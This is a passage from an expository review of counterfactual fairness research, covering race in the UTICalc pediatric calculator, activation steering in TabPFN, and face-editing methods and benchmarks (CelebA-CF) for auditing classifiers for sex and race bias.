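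Removing the identifying details slightly reduced accuracy for the two models that clearly responded to the swap. Young and Matthews measured agreement with the urgency levels that hospital staff had assigned, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement fell from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini and from 0.458 to 0.417 for GPT-4.1-Nano. Part of that loss may come from removing age, which is clinically relevant. Telling the models to ignore demographic details worked less well. Gemini changed as many ratings as before, and the share of ratings that changed rose to 34% for the Mistral model and 38% for the GPT model.

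### Race in a calculator for urinary infections

UTICalc is an online calculator that estimates the probability that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. Children this young cannot provide a urine sample on demand, so doctors may have to insert a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The calculator helps them decide whether to do so.

Race was once a standard part of this decision. According to *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* (2025), the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2011 guideline treated white girls and non-Black boys as at higher risk. The first version of UTICalc, released in 2018, used race, age, sex and circumcision, temperature, and whether the fever had another apparent source, and recommended a catheter when the risk was 2% or more. The second version, from 2020, kept race but alerted doctors when it had determined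 the recommendation. The Academy retired its guideline in May 2021 because it used race improperly. In 2022, UTICalc's developers replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and the duration of the fever.

Race did carry predictive information. *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022) pooled 11 studies and found that the odds of urinary tract infection were 2.4 times as high in non-Black children as in Black children. Even so, the new version of UTICalc, which omits race, was about as accurate as the old one. In *External Validation of the UTICalc with and Without Race*, Smith, Kshetrapal and colleagues (2023) tested both versions on 185 infected and 197 uninfected children and found an AUROC of 0.734 with race and 0.738 without it. The old version missed 12 infections, 10 of them in Black children, and the new one missed 6, 2 of them in Black children.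 In *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026) followed 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals. The new version had an AUROC of 0.84 and caught 96.4% of infections at the 2% threshold.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of removing race, because the new version also gained two inputs. The developers predicted that removing race would increase testing of Black children by 18% without finding more infections, according to Clay Smith, who quotes them on the medical site JournalFeed. The 2023 comparison suggests otherwise, with eight fewer missed infections among Black children, but the numbers are small.

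The current version passes any test that changes only the patient's recorded race, because race is no longer an input. It could still violate counterfactual fairness. For example, if doctors tested Black children less often under the old guideline, those children may have fewer recorded infections, which would lower their estimated risk.

### Whether the revision changed children's outcomes

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the first version with the current one on 292 test children. The gap between Black and non-Black children in the share of infections caught fell from 0.44 to 0.14. The overall share of children for whom the calculator recommended a catheter barely moved, from 59% to 56%. But the recommendation changed for 77 children, about a quarter of the total:

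| | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Newly recommended a catheter | 27 | 8 |
| No longer recommended a catheter | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

Here the model changed and the child's record stayed the same, but the table still shows that an average can stay steady in real clinical data despite many individual changes.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues also estimated each version's expected utility, which weights the value of every possible outcome by its probability. Their decision tree covered the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and possible antibiotic resistance. Expected utility was 0.950 for both versions, and the difference between racial groups did not change significantly. They conclude that making the predictions fairer did not make outcomes fairer.

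The design of the utility scale weakens this conclusion. The scale is based only on medical bills, such as $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit and about $24 for the catheter. A missed infection is scored as the cost of a second visit and a course of antibiotics, excluding any kidney damage, and a needless catheter is scored only as its price. The team also adjusted the scale so that testing and not testing are equally good at a risk of 2%, so changing the decision for a child near that threshold hardly affects the total.

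### Adjusting a model's internal activations

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, later put race back among the inputs to see whether its influence could be reduced without retraining the model. They used UTICalc's dataset of 1,686 children. Its seven yes-or-no inputs are race and the six inputs of the current calculator. Their model was TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on artificial datasets generated from causal models. Given a table of children with known diagnoses, it predicts another child's diagnosis without further training.

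The team made two counterfactual versions of each child's record. The first was an attribute flip, which changed only the recorded race. For the second, a language model, Llama 3, rewrote the record as if the child's race had been different. The team instructed it to avoid stereotypes and change only features that race could plausibly affect. For example, race cannot affect a child's age, but it might affect whether the child is circumcised or how long the parents wait before seeking care.

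An autoencoder learns such changes from patient records, whereas a language model relies on its training text. To check the rewritten records, the team estimated a causal graph from the data and discarded every record that conflicted with it, which left 271 of 398. The estimation algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. Both assumptions are doubtful for yes-or-no medical data, so a record that passes the check may still be wrong.

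Language models can rewrite whole documents in the same way. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) used Llama 3 to produce gender-swapped versions of English social care records, then compared the summaries that language models wrote of the original and swapped versions.

The adjustment to TabPFN, called activation steering, changes the numbers (activations) that pass between the network's 12 layers:

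1. Run the real and counterfactual records through the model and save the activations.
2. Switch off each layer in turn and measure how much the effect of race falls. This effect is the average absolute difference between a child's predicted probabilities on the two records.
3. At the layer with the largest fall, subtract the counterfactual activations from the real ones. The result is a vector that points from one version of the record to the other.
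4. Scale the vector to length 1, multiply it by a chosen strength, and add it to that layer's activations whenever the model makes a prediction.

In symbols, if a is the activation on the real record, a′ the activation on the counterfactual record and α the strength, then

v = a − a′, and each new activation becomes a + α · v / ‖v‖

The team chose layer 10 and a strength of 75. Switching off that layer had reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%, which is weak evidence that the model processes race mainly there.

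They also learned vectors from COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 Florida defendants used to predict reoffending, and tried every vector on both tasks. The table gives the changes in the effect of race and in accuracy. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Source of the vector | Effect of race, UTICalc | Accuracy, UTICalc | Effect of race, COMPAS | Accuracy, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
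| UTICalc, flips | −0.154 | −0.055 | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| UTICalc, language model | −0.021 | 0 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| COMPAS, flips | −0.125 | −0.010* | +0.165 | −0.025* |
| COMPAS, language model | −0.088 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.006* |

### Why the two UTICalc results are not comparable

The two rows for UTICalc measure different effects of race, so their reductions in unfairness are not directly comparable. With flips, the effect is the model's response to the recorded label alone. With the records written by Llama 3, it also includes the model's response to every other feature that Llama 3 changed. The vector learned from flips appears to remove far more unfairness while lowering accuracy by 5.5 points, and the vector learned from Llama 3's records appears to remove a little with no loss of accuracy.

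The groups of children also differ. The language model's results cover only the 271 children whose rewritten records passed the check. The model generated 398 records, which is also the number of Black children in the training data for UTICalc's current version, so the sample may include only Black children. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran acknowledge that the differences in sample size and filtering prevent a clean comparison.

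Accuracy did not change in the smaller sample because no child's predicted label changed, although the probabilities did. Those changes in probability could still change doctors' decisions, because a classifier normally switches its label at a probability of 50%, whereas UTICalc recommends a catheter at a risk of 2%.

The team measured the model's baseline AUROC of 0.809 and accuracy of 0.755 on its training data. This matters especially for TabPFN, because the table it uses to make predictions may include the correct diagnosis of the child it is assessing. Its accuracy on new children could be lower, and steering could reduce that accuracy by a different amount. Choosing the steering strength by its results on the same data also favours the method.

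Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran suggest that the vectors work across tasks because the model represents race similarly in both. Alternatively, a strong enough vector might make the model less responsive to every input, including the useful ones. Adding the same vector to both records of a pair leaves the difference between them intact at that layer, so the gap in predictions can shrink only if the rest of the network becomes less responsive to that difference. The vector learned from rewritten defendants' records reduced the effect of race on UTICalc four times as much as the vector learned from rewritten children's records, which may support the second explanation. Testing a random vector of the same strength would help to separate the two explanations, and UTICalc's 384 separate test children would allow a check on data new to the model.

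## Face classifiers tested with edited photographs

Researchers can change the recorded sex in a patient's file by editing one field, but to make a counterfactual photograph they have to produce a new picture of the same face. Before diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, they mostly did this with autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic.

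Much of this research used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Each has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling", "young" and "pale skin".

### Moving faces along a direction in latent space

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, asked whether a smile detector also responds to features that should not matter, such as make-up or a beard. They trained the detector and a GAN on CelebA, and then edited faces in four steps:

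1. Train an encoder that estimates the latent code of a photograph.
2. Collect the codes of 800 photographs with an attribute, such as heavy make-up, and 800 without it. Balance the two sets for smiling and for sex.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the attribute vector d.
4. Draw a random code z, generate a face, then add d to the code and generate a second face.

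The tested faces were therefore synthetic, and real photographs served only to find the directions. If G is the generator and f is the detector's probability of a smile, the sensitivity to an attribute is the average of

f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

Denton and colleagues also counted how often the edit changed the predicted label. The second column of the table gives the share of faces classified as smiling before the edit that lost the label, and the third gives the share of the other faces that gained it.

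| Edit | Smiling to not smiling | Not smiling to smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Beard removed | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |

The detector's errors on real photographs show the same pattern. It missed 13.0% of smiles on faces with a goatee and 6.7% on faces without one. It wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without it.

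The method uses no causal graph, and Denton and colleagues warn against using it to infer causal relationships between attributes. They also declined to edit faces along CelebA's "male" label. The label defines gender as binary and visible, and an edit based on it would only reproduce the features that correlate with the label among celebrities. Their results therefore concern visible features and do not test counterfactual fairness with respect to sex.

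### Changing apparent gender by degrees

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) edited the apparent gender and race of people in photographs to test four commercial services, from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, that attach descriptive labels to pictures.

Joo and Kärkkäinen edited the photographs with a modified Fader network, a type of autoencoder. The encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and training penalises it whenever another network can predict the person's gender from that code. The decoder receives gender separately, as a number a, so changing a makes the same face look more feminine or more masculine. Joo and Kärkkäinen trained the network on values of a between −1 and 1, but produced seven versions of each face using values between −2 and 2. For race, they produced five versions of each face.

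To avoid other changes, the researchers pasted only the edited facial skin back into the photograph, leaving the hair, clothes and background untouched, and held labelled features such as smiling and age constant. They did not use a causal graph. Keeping everything outside the face fixed resembles an attribute flip, because it leaves out any effect of gender that passes through hair or clothing.

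The photographs came from Google image searches for 129 occupations, with gender and ethnicity terms added to vary the results. The team collected 64,500 originals and made more than 300,000 edited images from them. For each label, they calculated the share of images that received it at each value of a, divided this by the share for the gender-neutral face, and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that more masculine faces receive the label more often.

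| Label | Service | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Clarifai | −0.273 |
| Secretary | Google | −0.140 |
| Nurse | Google | −0.073 |
| Nurse | IBM | −0.046 |
| Nurse | Amazon | −0.031 |
| Engineer | Google | 0.038 |
| Scientist | Clarifai | 0.070 |
| Attorney | Amazon | 0.113 |
| Scientist | IBM | 0.254 |

Some slopes matter much more in practice than others. The fitted frequency of IBM's "scientist" label rises from about half the neutral rate for the most feminine face to about one and a half times that rate for the most masculine. The fitted frequency of Amazon's "nurse" label falls by only about 12% of the neutral rate over the same range.

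Race had weaker effects than gender overall. 68 labels varied with gender and 36 with race, counting only those with a slope larger than 0.03 and a p-value below 0.001. None of the 36 came from Amazon. The effects of race did not always follow stereotypes. For example, IBM's service used "scientist" more often for faces edited to look Black.

Joo and Kärkkäinen suggest that the services learned these associations from pictures on the web. In the researchers' search results, 86% of the nurses were women. The researchers could not check this explanation because the companies' training data were unknown. A slope near zero does not mean that few labels changed, and the same is true of averages near zero in clinical flip tests.

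Both of these studies only audited existing classifiers. Neither team trained a fairer one, so their results give no accuracy cost.

### Adding a causal graph

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, objected that both earlier methods ignore how one attribute affects another. Making a face older, for example, should often turn the hair grey. Their method, ImageCFGen, combines a generator with a causal graph over the labelled attributes. The researcher supplies the graph, and the method estimates the equations from the labels. It then turns a photograph x with attributes a into a counterfactual image:

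1. An encoder E infers a latent code from x and a. The code represents what the labels leave out, such as the shape of the face.
2. The researcher sets the sensitive attribute to a new value. The equations then update every attribute that it causes, which gives a new list of attributes, a′.
3. A generator G combines the latent code with a′ to produce the counterfactual image.

In symbols, the counterfactual image is G(E(x, a), a′). These steps correspond to the abduction, action and prediction used for patient records.

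The generator cannot reproduce a photograph exactly, so Dash and colleagues compared each counterfactual image with a reconstruction of the original photograph, G(E(x, a), a), rather than with the photograph itself. Otherwise, a change in the classifier's output caused by lost detail could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

Sixty-six respondents also tried to pick out the edited image from pairs of one reconstruction and one counterfactual. They were right in 5.15 cases out of 10 on average, which is about chance. This is good evidence that the edits look as natural as the reconstructions, but it does not establish that the edits changed only the intended features.

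### Which further changes belong in the counterfactual

Suppose a smile detector is tested on a photograph of a woman wearing make-up, and an editor produces two male versions of her face. The numbers are invented:

| Image | Predicted probability of a smile |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the original | 80% |
| Male face, make-up kept | 76% |
| Male face, make-up removed | 62% |

If the graph has an arrow from sex to make-up, and the equations imply that this person would not have worn make-up as a man, then the last image is the counterfactual and sex changes the prediction by 18 percentage points. If the graph has no such arrow, the counterfactual man keeps the make-up and the effect is 4 points. Both cases use the same pictures and detector and differ only in the assumption about make-up.

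Dash and colleagues avoided this particular decision. They did not create counterfactuals for sex, because social perceptions of gender are inconsistent and any graph would risk building in biases. They used age instead, with arrows from youth to grey hair, a receding hairline and eyeglasses. They then tested a classifier that predicts CelebA's "attractive" label, using this score:

bias = P(label changes to attractive) − P(label changes to not attractive)

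Making young faces older gave a bias of −0.136, and making older faces younger gave 0.087. These figures include the classifier's response to the hair and glasses as well as the face.

### Reducing bias in an attractiveness classifier

The main experiments concerned hair colour, bangs and pale skin. Dash and colleagues assumed that none of these attributes affects another, so under the graph, editing one required no further changes to the image. They sampled 10,000 test photographs and used mirrored and brightened images as controls.

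| Edit | Labels changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |

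Brightening the picture changed more labels than any other edit, but it changed them equally often in each direction. For faces edited to have pale skin and black or brown hair, nearly all the changes were towards "attractive". The effect of pale skin is therefore probably not explained by a general response to lighter pictures.

The bias score is also an average. It was close to zero for adding bangs, even though that edit changed the label of about one face in ten. Dash and colleagues present a proof that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, but the proof holds only if the score is zero for each photograph separately.

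To reduce the bias, Dash and colleagues trained the classifier further with a logit penalty like the Stanford team's, applied to the reconstruction and the counterfactual image. They then chose the version with the lowest bias among those with at least 80% accuracy.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, black hair and pale skin | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Bias, blond hair and pale skin | 0.077 | −0.041 |
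| Bias, brown hair and pale skin | 0.154 | 0.012 |
| Accuracy | 82.6% | 82.3% |

Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, possibly because skin tone added little information about the "attractive" label once the classifier had the rest of the face. The theory predicts a small loss in that case. But accuracy here means agreement with the people who labelled CelebA, who may have preferred pale skin. As in the Stanford study, the same generator produced the counterfactuals for training and for the final test. Dash and colleagues call their method an early prototype that is unsuitable for deployment.

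### A graph estimated from the labels

Kang, Kim and Yoo (2022), in *Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Causal Graph-Based Attribute Translation*, took sex as the sensitive attribute A and used algorithms to estimate the causal graph from CelebA's labels. The graph has 104 arrows among sex and 29 other attributes. In it, sex directly affects 14 of those attributes, including blond hair, beards and eyeglasses, so a counterfactual man may have darker hair than the woman in the original photograph. Make-up is not among the 29 attributes, and the graph therefore has no rule for changing it.

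Estimating the graph avoids some personal judgements, but the arrows depend on who is in the dataset. Kang and colleagues suggest that sex affects whether people wear eyeglasses because female celebrities tend to wear contact lenses. That arrow might not hold for other people.

For each photograph, the method samples 100 sets of attributes for each sex, and an encoder and decoder produce the matching images. In the paper's formulas, these attributes come from the distribution for men or women in general. This is closer to an intervention than to a counterfactual, which would keep each person's own error terms, as ImageCFGen does.

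Kang and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict all 29 attributes, penalizing differences between its predictions for the male and female versions of each photograph. Like the Stanford team's penalty, theirs applies only to attributes that have the same value in both versions, so if the man has a beard and the woman does not, the classifier can give different answers about the beard without penalty.

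Disparity here is the gap between the probabilities that a photograph's male and female versions receive a given label, averaged over the test set. The table gives it in percentage points. Augmentation means adding the generated images to the training data without a penalty.

| Attribute | Baseline | Augmentation | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | 20.2 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| No beard | 19.4 | 21.4 | 13.4 |
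| Smiling | 10.8 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Blond hair | 6.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Double chin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 29 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

A smaller gap is not always an improvement. According to the graph, sex affects who has a beard or blond hair, so a classifier that recognised these features perfectly would still have a gap. The training penalty exempts these legitimate differences, but the reported gaps include them. When the gap for blond hair falls to 1.0, the classifier may have become worse at recognising blond hair.

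Accuracy fell as the penalty grew. Kang and colleagues plot an approximately linear trade-off between average accuracy and average disparity. Relative to the baseline, disparity fell faster than accuracy. Because accuracy is averaged across attributes, it could have fallen much more on a few of them.

### When the editor's mistakes look like bias

In the make-up example, suppose the graph has no arrow from sex to make-up but the editor removes the make-up anyway. The researcher would measure an effect of 18 points instead of 4 and attribute the 14 points caused by the editing mistake to the classifier's response to sex.

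Such mistakes are common because generators learn which features occur together. Denton and colleagues found that adding make-up sometimes also changed hair length or removed a beard. Their vector for high cheekbones changed the mouth, so they did not treat the smile detector's response to it as evidence of bias. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that standard editing tools often alter clothing, background or lighting when used to change a smile, eye colour or hair.

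Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) provide the most detailed evidence in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They used a GAN to vary skin colour, hair length and gender in synthetic faces, then tested two classifiers that predict gender. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, because the directions for hair length and gender overlapped in latent space. The researchers corrected this by removing from each direction the part it shared with the others.

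Some unwanted changes remained in the edited photographs, so the researchers paid people to rate every image for features such as facial hair, make-up and age. They then used a regression to estimate each feature's effect on the classifiers' errors, holding the other rated features constant. This method can adjust only for the rated features.

Both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women when tested on real photographs of members of parliament. Skin colour had a negligible effect in the test on edited faces, while gender, hair length, age and facial hair mattered. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to hair length. Hardly any light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so errors caused by short hair looked like errors caused by dark skin.

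Unwanted changes may also have hidden some bias in their test. The generator tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned man look female, which the team noticed only after collecting the ratings. A gender classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which would make dark-skinned women artificially easy to classify and could hide a real effect of skin colour. The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long-haired men did not have higher error rates.

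*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024), which compares editing methods for faces and brain scans, points out that automatic measures of whether an edit worked also depend on trained models. A model that has learned to associate make-up with women might classify an edited face as male only if the make-up has been removed too.

Newer editors produce better images but can still make these errors. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion editor trained on CelebA failed to add beards to female faces because that combination is rare in the data. When it changed the "male" attribute, it removed make-up but kept the hair length. In effect, the editor's training data determined which features changed with sex, although the causal graph should specify this. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* judges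 the earlier GAN and autoencoder methods too unreliable for evaluating counterfactual fairness, and uses diffusion edits that people have checked.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the face, as Joo and Kärkkäinen had done. They used a Google image model to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. The intended race and gender were visible in 97.9% of the images, and further checks suggested that editing errors did not explain the results.

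The team then showed pairs of versions to five models that interpret images and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to choose the man when asked who appeared to earn more, and the woman when asked whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. Like Balakrishnan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues only audited models, so they did not measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fair.

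## Face benchmarks checked by people, and the conflict with group fairness

Mistakes in edited photographs of faces can look like bias in a classifier, so Jung, Yu and colleagues had people check the edits before using them as a test. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, introduced two sets of photographs paired with checked edits, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Its main finding is that a classifier can give almost everyone the same answer after their apparent sex is edited, yet still have very different error rates for men and women.

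### Building the two benchmarks

The photographs came from the test sets of CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a smaller dataset of faces. The protected attribute A was sex in both datasets, and the classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. The team picked 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, with each set split equally among men with the target feature, men without it, women with it and women without it.

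They edited each photograph with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions, using the prompt "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse.

To define a correct edit, the team asked GPT-4o for 20 visual features associated with sex and, with advice from fairness experts, kept nine: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. They added make-up as a tenth, although it is not a sex characteristic, because the editor tended to remove it when making a face masculine and they did not want to reject images for that alone.

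This list serves as a causal graph: the features on it may change with sex, and all others should stay the same. Hair length is not on the list, so an edit that changes the sex of a long-haired woman should produce a long-haired man. Because the list includes make-up, the benchmark counts a classifier's response to missing make-up as a response to sex.

Five students judged every pair, and the team kept the 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs that received at least three "correct" votes. For CelebA, the students rejected 57% of the pairs made from photographs of women and 80% of those made from photographs of men, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs start from a photograph of a woman.

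Five other people then rated the surviving pairs. A majority judged that the sex had changed in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling stayed the same in an average of 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs. Nobody rated hair length in this second check, although it became central to the team's explanation of their results.

### Two measures of fairness

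Counterfactual disparity is here the share of pairs whose two versions get different labels. Group fairness means equalized odds. For a yes-or-no label, the equalized-odds gap is the larger of two differences between men and women, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate:

gap = max over y of | P( Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y ) − P( Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y ) |

If a classifier recognises blond hair in 90% of blond women and 45% of blond men, and wrongly reports it in 4% of non-blond women and 1% of non-blond men, the gap is 45 percentage points. The team measured the gap and the accuracy on the original test photographs, and used the edited pairs only to measure the disparity.

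### Disparity fell while the gap stayed large

The team compared a baseline model with two ways of training on edited photographs. Augmentation adds the edited images to the training data. Counterfactual pairing instead adds a logit penalty like the Stanford team's, but exempts no pairs. In the table, accuracy and disparity are percentages and the gap is in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, CelebA | Disparity, CelebA | Gap, CelebA | Accuracy, LFW | Disparity, LFW | Gap, LFW |
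|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Augmentation | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

On CelebA, pairing cut the disparity by three quarters, to 2.53%, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so the classifier made about a third more errors. The benchmark has only 230 pairs, and the disparity fell from about 24 of them to about six. A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. But the second group of raters thought the sex had not changed properly in about eight pairs, so the benchmark cannot measure disparities much lower than 2.53%.

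The rise in the gap from 47.10 to 51.01 is much less certain, because each figure is an average over four training runs and the baseline's gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 points between runs. The increase on LFW is also within the variation between runs. On CelebA, augmentation more than halved the disparity and slightly narrowed the gap, while accuracy fell by only 0.12 points. These results are good evidence that a classifier can come close to counterfactual fairness and remain very unequal between groups, but weak evidence that improving one kind of fairness makes the other worse.

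According to an appendix, the pairing model was 75.2% accurate on the edited CelebA-CF photographs. It gives both versions of a person the same label in 97.5% of pairs, so its accuracy on the real photographs in the benchmark must also be about 75%. Most of its mistakes therefore occur on both versions of a person, and counterfactual disparity does not count those. The model's accuracy on the whole test set is much higher, probably because blond men are rare there and the team oversampled them for the benchmark.

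### Hair length as an explanation

Jung and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies of tabular data, which they say showed that counterfactual fairness implies group fairness. Those findings were narrower, because the link that Anthis and Veitch derived holds only for particular causal graphs. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions, but the proof assumes no confounding, meaning no hidden common cause links sex to the other variables.

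Such assumptions fail for photographs, according to Jung and colleagues, because of a third attribute, G, that is correlated with A but not caused by it. A table usually records sex as a fixed characteristic that comes before everything else in the record, whereas in a photograph sex consists of visible signs such as a beard or a jawline. The team's main example of G is hair length. Bearded people usually have short hair, but the beard does not cause it.

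Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair in 90% of blond people with long hair and 50% of those with short hair, and ignores the face. Changing a woman to a man in an image without changing the hair never changes the classifier's prediction, so its counterfactual disparity is zero. But if 80% of blond women and 20% of blond men have long hair, the classifier recognises blond hair in 82% of the women and 58% of the men, a gap of 24 points.

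The paper's theorem limits how large this gap can be. Let X_Y be the part of the image that shows the target feature, and let g and g′ be two possible appearances of G. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

| P( Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y ) − P( Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y ) | ≤ E[ max over g, g′ of | P( Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, g ) − P( Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, g′ ) | ]

where the average on the right is over images with Y = y. In words, the difference between the sexes cannot exceed the classifier's average sensitivity to G. In the example, that sensitivity is 40 points. The gap would reach 40 if every blond woman had long hair and every blond man had short hair, and it would be zero if hair length were unrelated to sex. The theorem therefore guarantees a small gap when a fair classifier ignores G, but it does not predict a large gap whenever the classifier uses G.

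The theorem also assumes that no open path connects A to the target feature. That assumption does not fit CelebA well, because most of the blond people in it are women.

The result also depends on what counts as an effect of A, as it did with make-up. If sex means being treated as a man or a woman from birth, social norms make hair length an effect of A, and the classifier in the example would violate counterfactual fairness. So part of the conflict between the two criteria comes from the decision not to count hair length as an effect of A.

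### Testing the explanation

The team built an artificial dataset, CIFAR-10B, so that they could control the correlation between A and G. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and merged the classes into two. A was the presence of random noise in the picture, and G was a distortion of its contrast. They added noise to 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other, so a model could use noise as a clue to the class, but an unreliable one. They then varied how often noise and distorted contrast occurred together.

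They also measured the share of predictions that change when only G changes. When A and G were strongly correlated, changing the contrast changed 21% of the baseline's predictions and 41% of the pairing model's. Pairing had cut the disparity from 17.9% to 2.1%, but the pairing model's gap was 33.2 points, compared with 27.5 for the baseline. The pairing model's gap grew with the correlation between A and G, as expected under the explanation.

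For CelebA, the researchers painted strokes by hand on 160 photographs to mark where to add or remove hair, and a second diffusion editor filled in the marked areas. Changing hair length altered 15.3% of the baseline's predictions and 20.4% of the pairing model's, a difference of about eight photographs. Some sensitivity to hair length is also reasonable in this task, because short hair gives a classifier less information about hair colour.

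The results on the edited photographs in CelebA-CF offer further support, with an equalized-odds gap of 15.9 points for the baseline and 62.8 for the pairing model. An edited woman has a masculine face but often keeps her long hair, so the baseline receives two opposing clues that partly cancel. The pairing model has learned to ignore the face, so nothing offsets the clue from the hair. The same pattern would arise with any other feature that the editor leaves unchanged, such as clothing. The pairing model's internal features predicted hats (73%) and bangs (68%) better than hair length (65%), so hair length may not be the most important example of G.

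Jung and colleagues suggest that a network that cannot use one easy clue relies more on the others. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analysed this effect in a simplified linear model and tested it on photographs of birds where the background and a watermark were both misleading clues to the type of bird. Training a classifier to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds whose watermark pointed to the wrong type, because the background had been outweighing the watermark. But the lowest accuracy of any group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and in the linear model this minimum never falls when the classifier ignores one more clue.

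### Learning from an ordinary classifier

If the baseline relies less on G than the pairing model does, it can serve as a guide. Jung and colleagues' own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses the baseline as a "teacher" for a new network, the "student":

1. Run both versions of each training photograph through the teacher and save its internal representation of each.
2. Average the two representations. The average should contain little information about sex, because one version looks male and the other female.
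3. Train the student to match this average on both versions while it also learns the correct labels.

Write x for a photograph, x′ for its edited version, and f_T and f for the representations that the teacher and the student compute. The target for a pair is then t = ½ [ f_T(x) + f_T(x′) ], and the student minimises

classification loss + μ · average of ½ ( ‖ f(x) − t ‖² + ‖ f(x′) − t ‖² ) + λ · pairing penalty

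where μ and λ are weights. The second step resembles the averaging rule of Zhou and colleagues, but it averages representations instead of predictions and weights the two versions equally. The last column of the table gives the share of predictions that change with G, which is contrast in CIFAR-10B and hair length in CelebA.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Disparity | Gap | Changed by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
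| CIFAR-10B | Baseline | 78.01 | 17.90 | 27.46 | 21.38 |
| CIFAR-10B | Pairing | 75.26 | 2.05 | 33.23 | 41.46 |
| CIFAR-10B | Distillation | 78.49 | 2.85 | 7.30 | 11.66 |
| CelebA | Baseline | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 15.27 |
| CelebA | Pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 20.37 |
| CelebA | Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 10.85 |

On CelebA, distillation shrank the gap by nearly three quarters, far more than the variation between runs. Its disparity is higher than pairing's, but only by about four pairs. It also correctly classified about 90% of the edited photographs in CelebA-CF, compared with 75% for pairing, so its consistency does not come from repeating the same mistakes.

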